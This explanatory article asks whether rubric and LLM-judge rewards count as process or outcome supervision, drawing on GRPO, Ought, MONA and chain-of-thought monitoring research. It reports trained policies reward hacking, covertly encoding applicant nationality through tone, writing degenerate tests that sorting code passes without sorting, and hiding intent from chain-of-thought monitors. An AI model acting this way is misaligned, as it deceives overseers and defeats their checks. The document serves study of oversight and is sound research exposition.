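# Do rubric and AI-judge rewards count as process or outcome supervision?

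## How a rubric or an AI judge produces a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving each of its attempts a numerical score and adjusting the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*.

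For some tasks, a short script can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with a known one. For many others, developers now use a second language model, an *LLM judge*, to do the scoring. They often give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria that is usually specific to one prompt. This practice has blurred the older distinction between outcome and process supervision. *Outcome supervision* is feedback that depends only on the result. *Process supervision* is feedback on how the policy reached the result, though researchers use the term in more than one sense. A script that checks final answers clearly provides outcome supervision, but a judge's score is harder to classify, because doing so requires knowing how the score is produced and what it changes in the model.

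### One turn of the training loop

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and picks each with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different responses. For each prompt, training draws several responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable.

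The training procedure has the model attempt each problem many times because it learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of a model that attempts the same maths problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, there is no failure to move away from. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of over five million attempts.

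Models of this kind first write a *chain of thought*, in which they try out ideas and check them, and then a *response*, which is the text they deliver and may also show some working. Developers often hide the chain of thought from users. DeepSeek's prompt template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so that software could separate the two. A reward can then depend on only one of them. When DeepSeek trained the later model, DeepSeek-R1, for helpfulness, it scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored everything, including the reasoning.

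### Scoring a response against its group

A raw score means little by itself, since 0.6 may be a poor result on an easy prompt and an excellent one on a hard prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing each response with the others drawn for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ responses has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then response $i$ receives the *advantage*

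$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose one attempt in eight is right (reward 1) and seven are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lone success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1.

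When all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

Some later methods change the formula. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits the division, citing recent practice. These changes affect how strongly each prompt influences the model, but not what the reward measures.

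In the ordinary version of GRPO, every token of the output gets the same advantage. A correct final answer therefore raises the probability of everything before it, including mistaken steps, and a wrong one lowers the probability of sound steps along with bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a second version, in which a scoring model rates each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Knowing that a developer used GRPO is therefore not enough to tell whether the model received process or outcome supervision.

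A reward based almost entirely on results can greatly change how a model reasons, because some ways of reasoning produce more correct answers than others. A change in reasoning therefore doesn't show that the reward supervised the process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned reward only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right tags. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

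### Where the score comes from

The most reliable source of reward is a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training on such *answer-checking rewards*. It gave a fixed reward if a deterministic function confirmed that the answer was correct, and zero otherwise. DeepSeek used a similar method. For mathematics, the policy had to write its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a script could find it. For programming problems, the software ran the policy's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better) in large training runs.

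But most requests to a language model have no single correct answer to check against. Two good replies to a worried patient may have almost no wording in common, and no script can tell either from a bad one. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, from the newsletter cameronrwolfe, notes that the properties that make answer-checking reliable also limit it to domains with clear outcomes that software can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older approach, developers collect many human choices between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model to predict them. This works in any domain, but it takes a lot of data, and because the preferences arrive in bulk, developers have little control over which qualities the reward model picks up. It often picks up unwanted preferences about length and formatting.

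A judge can instead give one overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up as a baseline. The judge was told to rate the overall quality of a response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), and the training code rescaled the mark to lie between 0 and 1. The instructions did not define quality. The judge might therefore reward the conclusion, the working or the prose, in proportions that depend on its own training, and we cannot tell which from the mark alone. A variant also gave the judge a reference answer for comparison, which at least showed it what a good response looks like.

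A rubric states the standard explicitly. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) count interpretability and control among the main reasons rubrics have spread, because people can read the criteria and developers can change them. Some developers apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt, and others produce a new rubric for each. Gunjal and colleagues had a stronger language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* describes deriving rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and giving the judge background material that the policy never receives.

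To turn a rubric into a single number, the *rubric reward*, the most direct method is a weighted sum. The judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

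### A worked example

One question in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer applies a standard formula, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because rapid full correction is risky. This example uses three of the rubric's seven criteria: the response applies the formula (labelled essential), recommends about 150 mEq (essential), and explains why the first correction should be partial (important). In training, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0 and an important one 0.7, so these three weights total 2.7.

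Take four invented responses as one GRPO group:

| Response | Formula (1.0) | About 150 mEq (1.0) | Explanation (0.7) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: formula, right dose, explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.43 |
| B: formula, right dose, no explanation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | +0.45 |
| C: right dose, no working at all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.94 |
| D: formula, recommends the full 780 mEq | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.94 |

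C gives the right dose with no grounds for it, while D gives correct arithmetic but a dose about five times too large. They receive the same reward, so training discourages them equally. The four criteria left out, one of which concerns the risk of overcorrection, might separate them in practice. But in the weighted sum itself, a point for the working counts the same as a point for the answer.

An answer-checking program that looked only for the dose would give A, B and C a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, so the advantages would be about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for D. Training would then encourage response C, a bare number, which it discouraged under the rubric. The program would also give A and C the same reward, whereas the rubric ranks them far apart. Partial credit is part of the appeal of rubrics even where a checkable answer exists, because it gives the training procedure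 differences to work with in groups that a yes-or-no check would score as all right or all wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second way of aggregating. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the entire rubric with its importance labels, and returns one mark from 1 to 10, which the training code again rescales:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = f(x, y, \{d_1, \dots, d_k\})$$

where $f$ stands for the judge and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the criteria. A judge working this way could put D well below C on the ground that an overdose is worse than a missing calculation, which the fixed weights in the table do not allow. The price is that nobody can read off afterwards which criterion moved the mark. The method did best overall in their experiments, though they grant that explicit weights are easier to interpret.

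### What the word "rubric" leaves open

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer-checking reward is a rubric reward with one criterion ($k = 1$), "the final answer matches". The reward formula can therefore express pure outcome supervision. It can also express something close to the opposite, as in a class of methods in Shan and Shao's survey whose criteria apply to the separate steps of a reasoning trace. The bicarbonate rubric falls in between because its criteria cover both the bicarbonate formula and the dose.

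The same mixture occurs when the policy is an *agent*, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task and produces a file or other output. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examines judges including one that reads the record of an agent's actions but cannot open the files. On one benchmark, this judge's error rate was 5.9% for criteria about whether particular data values were accurate, because the record contains the action that wrote each value. The rate was 17.0% for criteria about visual presentation, which look similar in a rubric but call for different evidence because they depend on how the finished product turned out.

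A rubric can list facts that the answer must contain or steps that the work must follow, so you can't tell from the word "rubric" alone which one is being rewarded. Some researchers treat outcome-based training as a reason to expect models to game their evaluations or to scheme, meaning to pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether training on a judge's scores counts as outcome-based.

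## Choosing which meaning of "process" to apply

Whether a judge's score counts as process or outcome supervision depends partly on what "process" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. In most technical papers, process supervision is *step feedback*, a separate verdict on each step of the reasoning. The research organization Ought used the term more broadly for *decomposed work*, in which people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. In some safety research, it means *foresight approval*, where an overseer rewards an action for looking like a good step, without seeing what it leads to.

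### Step feedback

Papers that use the step-feedback meaning usually cite two studies, both on mathematics. One is *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of *correct* answers that the model reached with at least one wrong step, according to human annotators. For example, one model correctly worked out that a man who uses six face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but one of its steps said "there are 2 days in a day".

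Their most outcome-based method had a model write many solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people, which gave it guidance on every step. Final-answer error was almost the same, at 23.5% for the outcome-based method and 22.3% for the process-based one, but trace error was 19.8% and 11.4%. The outcome-based method therefore produced about as many right answers, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. The trace figures are rough because they depend on whether one annotator or both had to spot a mistake. They range from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome-based method and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the process-based one.

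Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to predict whether a solution is correct, one using labels for whether the final answer was right and the other using human labels on the steps. The first model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on. The researchers suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer independently. Training a policy against this model rather than directly against final answers reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

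*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* builds a training method on a similar effect. The method rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds, but the judge also gets better at checking steps. The explanation for this assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which is reasonable for a proof but doubtful for a sales pitch.

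Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. Its score for a whole solution was the product of its step probabilities,

$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ of solution $y$ is correct and $n$ is the number of steps. A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked one per problem. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process-trained reward model scored 72.9% and an outcome-trained one 63.8%.

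Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. To save money, they used the large reward model instead of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results than the alternatives. In one alternative, the large reward model examined every step of a solution and marked the solution correct only if it found no bad step. The researchers called this *outcome* supervision because the smaller model received one verdict for the whole solution. They acknowledged that checking final answers is more explicitly outcome-based, but thought the single verdict was the more relevant baseline. In their usage, then, a judge can inspect the whole process and still provide outcome supervision.

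They also argued that process supervision is "inherently safer", since it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of treating a good result as a sign of good behaviour. Their experiments didn't test this, because they never trained a policy on the reward models' scores and so couldn't observe whether it would learn to exploit them.

Process supervision still usually means feedback on individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) uses this definition and warns that policies can learn to exploit flaws in a model that scores steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same definition but replaces the learned step scorer with programmatic checks. Under this definition, a rubric reward counts as process supervision when the judge applies criteria to separate steps and training keeps the verdicts separate.

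### Decomposed work

Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* in 2022, some months before the DeepMind paper, which cites it. Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the process end, developers build a system from parts that people understand and supervise its reasoning steps directly. At the outcome end, they optimize the whole system at once for its final results.

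The post's non-AI example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its plan for unfolding in space, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. For an AI system, Ought's example is a literature review on iron supplements. Someone clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study for relevance, design and bias, discards the weak ones and summarizes the rest. A developer could train a model on each step separately, with people demonstrating or correcting that step.

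The unit of supervision here is a job, which may be much larger than a line of reasoning. A visible division into parts is also not enough. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with one network that represents the position, another that predicts what a move will do, and a third that evaluates the result. Training optimizes all three together for expected reward, so none of them has to do its nominal job in a way that a person could follow.

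Ought expected most systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. One example is WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. A fully process-based version would train separate models to write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarize them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. WebGPT follows the same steps but learns whichever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers.

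Another example is an adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor, who examines them with AI tools before their results are known. An intermediate version recommends only decisions that a person would choose in advance, but uses predicted long-term returns to choose among those that look about equally good.

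One of Ought's two main reasons for preferring process is that outcomes are often unavailable. Training a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts or major policy decisions would mean waiting decades, but people can assess the reasoning behind them now. A field that relied on outcomes would make faster progress on skills with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, than on long-term forecasting or policy.

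The other reason is that outcome measures encourage gaming. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they optimize a proxy that doesn't fully separate what is good from what seems good. A capable enough system may find it easier to get a high score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. Ought hoped to avoid this by building systems from components whose roles people understand.

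Both reasons apply to LLM judges, though they support different answers. Developers often use judges because they have no outcome to measure, which is the situation Ought had in mind. But a judge that marks a finished product on how good it seems is applying the kind of proxy Ought feared. Its mark doesn't count as process supervision just because there is no measurable result.

Ought acknowledged the competition from end-to-end training, which can almost always improve a system on any single metric but, in doing so, erodes the separate meaning of the system's parts. End-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

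### Foresight approval

Uesato and colleagues experimented with reasoning steps but noted that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions. They imagined an assistant that repeatedly serves the same users. If developers optimize it for total user satisfaction, it may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, the reward for an action doesn't depend on how that action later changes their preferences.

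Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of all later rewards up to the last step $T$, with a factor $\gamma$ that can reduce the weight of distant ones. An early action can therefore earn credit by setting up a later success, honest or not. MONA removes the second term and puts an overseer's approval in its place:

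$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. The overseer may be a person or another model, but it must not base its approval on the action's observed consequences.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications. In the first step, a language model summarized an application, and a judge (a fixed copy of a similar model) rated from 0 to 10 how far the summary discussed or hinted at the applicant's nationality. Higher ratings brought larger penalties. In the second step, the language model saw only its own summary and decided whether to accept the application. It received a reward of +1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 if not.

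The researchers set the labels to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. The labels agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, so a policy that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards to train one policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA. The ordinary policy scored above 0.4 while its penalties for mentioning nationality stayed close to zero. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationality and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA policy scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference to its performance.

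A judge scored the intermediate step for both policies, but only one of them cheated. The policies differed in whether the reward for the final decision also trained the summary. A second experiment, on programming, had a similar result. The policy wrote ten tests, which a judge checked for correctness, and then wrote code to pass them. On a sorting problem, the ordinary policy wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy wrote code that sorted the list.

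The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the nationality penalty in one run, which rewarded open mentions of nationality, and the ordinary policy still encoded it covertly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the penalty taught the policy to hide nationality. It is better evidence about what happens when the reward for a result affects earlier steps.

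Foresight approval fails if outcomes influence it. In another version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's rating with the reward a frozen model earned when it made the decision from the summary. Even under MONA, the policy soon learned to use tone to steer the frozen model's decision.

MONA also has drawbacks. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a reply that flatters the user. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize beforehand, like the Go program AlphaGo's move that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of their time. Getting good approval may be the harder problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits their toy experiment, in which an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. In small pilot runs with overseers that had learned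 their approvals from data, the best calibrated one produced no observed cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

### Which kind of training is safer?

In a 2025 online discussion, Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, disputed that safety researchers had once broadly agreed to avoid outcome-based training. As he remembered it, many people at OpenAI explicitly preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, because they didn't want to put optimization pressure on the chain of thought. He guessed that only five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons.

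Shah himself was still keen on it. He had no objection to outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers, but the distinction mattered much more to him for long tasks whose success is hard to define.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) explains the opposite preference. It describes training agents with a monitor that reads their chain of thought for signs of cheating. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the agents more capable and better aligned under light optimization, but with too much optimization they kept cheating at a significant rate and hid their intent. Developers who want to check a model's chain of thought for warning signs therefore have a reason not to base rewards on it.

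These positions are compatible because OpenAI's worry is about feedback on written thoughts, which is close to step feedback, while Shah proposes foresight approval of actions. An overseer can approve an action without scoring the chain of thought. A developer could satisfy both sides by leaving the thoughts unscored and rewarding each action in a long task on its apparent merits. Even then the thoughts aren't fully protected, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its thoughts look safe too. Farquhar and colleagues themselves warn against putting a monitor's score into ordinary full-length reinforcement learning unless the developer can tolerate encoded reasoning.

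Some disagreement remains. Lightman and colleagues expected rewards for a model's reasoning to be safer, but OpenAI's later results count against that, at least under strong optimization. I give the later results more weight because they come from trained policies, although a monitor that looks for cheating isn't the same as a labeller who checks algebra. It is also unclear whether process-based training can compete. Shah acknowledged signs that developers would keep using outcome-based training even for long, hard-to-check tasks, but he didn't consider the matter settled.

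### One essay under three meanings

Suppose a model writes an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars, and the essay sets out its argument in full. A judge considers whether the reasons support the conclusion and gives a single score of 7 out of 10, which training applies to the whole text.

This is outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense. The judge may have tested every inference, but training uses only the essay's overall score of 7. Lightman and colleagues classed the same arrangement, with a single verdict, as outcome supervision.

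On Ought's spectrum, the essay falls in between, nearer the outcome end. One signal optimizes the whole essay, and the research, the weighing of evidence and the conclusion aren't trained separately. Dividing the essay into paragraphs with clear headings doesn't change that, just as having three networks doesn't make MuZero process-based. On the other hand, Ought also contrasts process with judging something by how well it works in practice, and this judge scores the essay without observing how the town fares without cars.

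The mark is process supervision in the foresight-approval sense, provided the judge's standard doesn't come from observed results. The essay is one action, and the judge approves it before anyone acts on it. An outcome would be what happened to the street afterwards. But the mark is process supervision only in a minimal sense, because with one step there are no later rewards to cut off, so MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning would train the policy in the same way. If the essay gets its 7 because it makes a bad argument sound convincing, MONA gives no protection, since this happens within a single step.

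Other ways of rewarding the same essay produce different combinations:

| Source of the reward | Step feedback | Decomposed work | Foresight approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark for the finished essay | Outcome | In between, nearer outcome | Process, with only one step |
| A mark for each step of the argument, with later marks also credited to earlier steps | Process | In between | Outcome |
| Separate training for research, outline and draft, each on an overseer's approval alone | Process | Process | Process |
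| The state of the street a year after closure | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |

The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is a real example of the second row, since each token's advantage includes the scores of later steps. Most readers of the technical literature would call it process supervision, but an early step can still earn credit for setting up a later one, which MONA rules out.

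### Stating which meaning applies

A classification should say which meaning of "process" it uses, as in "outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense". In the step-feedback sense, supervision counts as process supervision if training receives separate verdicts on individual steps. In the decomposed-work sense, it counts if people understand what each part is for and train each part to do that job. In the foresight-approval sense, it counts if nothing that happens after an action can change the reward for that action. Otherwise, the reward is at least partly outcome-based.

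When a technical paper says "process supervision" without qualification, the term most likely means step feedback. Safety claims need more care, because evidence for one meaning doesn't support claims about another. In the loan experiment, for example, a judge scored the ordinary policy's intermediate step, and the policy still found a way to cheat.

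## Establishing what the judge is shown

A judge can't assess reasoning it never receives, so the first thing to establish is exactly what text the training software passes to it. This alone can rule out some claims of process supervision. For example, if the judge receives only the number at the end of a solution, its score can't be feedback on the individual steps.

### Five kinds of material

A judge may receive anything from the answer alone to a full account of the policy's actions and their results. Many set-ups combine several of the materials below.

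| The judge receives | Process claims this permits | Process claims this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted final answer | At most, approval of the answer as a single action before anyone acts on it | The judge assessed the working |
| The whole response | The judge assessed the working shown there, as a whole or step by step | The judge assessed reasoning or actions that the response leaves out |
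| The chain of thought | The judge assessed the written reasoning, as a whole or step by step | The judge assessed tool use that the chain of thought doesn't mention |
| The record of actions and tool calls | The judge assessed what the agent did; foresight approval, if the record stops at the action under review | The judge assessed the reasoning behind the actions, unless the record includes it |
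| What happened after the actions | Step feedback given in hindsight, if the judge also receives the steps | Foresight approval of those actions |

The middle column gives the most a developer could claim. A judge that sees the entire chain of thought may still return a single verdict, which Lightman and colleagues counted as outcome supervision. Knowing what the judge sees is also little help in classifying decomposed work, because the classification depends on how developers divide a job and train its parts.

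Action records need particular care because they usually include tool outputs. Suppose an agent edits a program and then runs the tests, which all pass. If a judge reads the whole record before rating the edit, its rating isn't foresight approval, because the record shows that the edit worked. To get foresight approval, the developer has to cut the record off before the result of the edit appears. The judge can still see the results of earlier actions, because the agent also had them when it chose the edit.

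A chain of thought may leave out some of what led to the answer, so a judge that reads it may be grading an incomplete account of how the model worked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, compared with earlier models.

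Some judges also receive a reference answer or background documents. These affect the standard the judge applies, but they don't show it any more of the policy's work.

### Reading access off a judge prompt

The best evidence is the prompt that the training software sends to the judge. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, train models on open-ended tasks such as medical consultation, and they list what their judge prompt contains: the user's question $x$, the policy's output $o$ and one rubric criterion $c$. The judge must answer True or False. The reward is

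$$r(x, o \mid c, w) = w \cdot \mathbb{I}\left[z = \text{True}\right], \qquad z \sim p_{\text{judge}}(\cdot \mid x, o, c)$$

where $w$ is the criterion's weight, $z$ is the judge's verdict, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the verdict is True and 0 otherwise. The symbols after the bar in $p_{\text{judge}}$ are the judge's inputs. They include no reference answer and no report of what happened after the user received the advice.

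Zhang and colleagues define $o$ as every token the policy generates in reply to the question, so the judge receives the whole response. Their policies are small "Instruct" models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which don't write a separate chain of thought, so any reasoning they write is in the text the judge reads.

To establish what supervised a policy, a reader needs the prompt used in training, because researchers may use a different one to test the finished policy. Zhang and colleagues use different prompt templates and different judges for training and testing. Their training judge is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before training, while their main test judge is a stronger outside model.

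Reading the prompt also helps check a paper's own labels. *Grad2Reward* describes its rewards as "dense process rewards". The method calculates how strongly each token influenced the judge's verdict and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. But the judge still gives one verdict per criterion on the entire output, so the token rewards are not separate judgments of whether each step was sound.

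### When the working is part of the response

The phrase "the judge sees only the response" can describe two arrangements. If the policy writes a separate chain of thought, the judge doesn't see it. Otherwise, the policy's written reasoning is all in the response, so the judge sees it.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3 models in "Non-Thinking" form on mathematics problems. They prompt the models to write each solution under numbered step headings and put the final answer in a box. A judge reads the solution and, for each rubric item, reports whether the solution meets the item's description and which step the item concerns.

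The same training run has two other sources of reward that don't use the judge. One checks whether the extracted answer is correct, and the other checks the format, specifically whether the response has step headings and a boxed answer. Because the judge assesses the working and the answer check directly rewards a correct result, readers need to check separately what each part of the reward can access.

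If Xie and colleagues had used a model with a separate chain of thought and still sent the judge only the response, the judge would have seen a written-up solution and none of the thinking before it. The judge's instructions could have stayed the same. Besides the judge, the check therefore has to cover which model the researchers trained, whether it wrote separate thoughts, and whether the software removed them before scoring. If a paper doesn't include these details, the classification has to remain open.

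Even a separate chain of thought doesn't guarantee that all of a model's reasoning stays out of its output. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the output, and sometimes think in the output. A judge that receives only the output would then still read some of the reasoning.

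### Seeing the reasoning and grading it

A judge can be shown the reasoning without being asked to grade it. It may be told to check only whether the final answer is correct, with the chain of thought left in the input by default. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, the judge must connect each rubric item to a step, so it has to use the reasoning.

Instructions alone don't determine what a judge rewards, though, because a language model's verdict can depend on anything in its prompt. A judge told to grade only the answer may score it higher when the reasoning sounds confident, or lower when the reasoning includes an admission of guessing. The reward then partly depends on the reasoning, even though no criterion mentions it.

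A comparison test can measure this. The developer takes a set of training samples and has the judge score each one twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, keeping everything else the same. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* suggests dividing the average difference by the spread of rewards during training:

$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{\text{mean}_i\left(r_i^{\text{with}} - r_i^{\text{without}}\right)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

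Here $r_i^{\text{with}}$ and $r_i^{\text{without}}$ are the two scores for sample $i$, and $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because small changes in a judge's prompt can change its verdicts, the review suggests averaging the scores over several versions of the prompt. If the average score falls from 6.0 to 5.9 when the judge sees the reasoning, and rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the relative effect is −0.05, a drop of a twentieth of a standard deviation.

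The average can mislead, however, so the standard deviation of the differences is also worth reporting. If the reasoning raises half the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average difference is zero even though the reasoning affects every score, and the standard deviation is one point. If it lowers every score by one point, the relative effect is −0.5 and the standard deviation is zero, but a method like GRPO would train the policy exactly as before, because it compares responses only with others in the same group.

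Redwood Research also describes another form of the test, in which the developer changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. This test can run automatically on a large random sample, so it can find judges that nobody knew had access to the chain of thought. Neither form gives a clear result when the policy reasons in the response, because removing or changing the reasoning also changes the work the judge is supposed to score.

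### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research, this revealed that some judges had accidentally had access to the policy's chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the complete records of the policy's attempts).

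OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. Judges with and without access agreed about as often as two judges without access whose prompts differed slightly. The models' measured monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

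The reviewer, who saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings, mostly agreed with them and said they removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The findings are strong evidence against a large effect, but they could have missed a small one. Two judges without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time simply because their prompts differ, so the comparison couldn't rule out a 1% change caused by the reasoning.

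A rare effect could also matter. The reviewer imagines a policy that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall, and gets a lower reward only in those cases. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The policy might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%.

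Small effects of the reasoning on rewards are harder to dismiss when the training run is large. The reviewer estimates that if these effects have a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the rewards, training on $N$ trajectories changes the chain of thought about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ trajectories whose rewards depend entirely on it. A run of 100 million trajectories would then be equivalent to 10,000 such trajectories. This estimate is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its runs.

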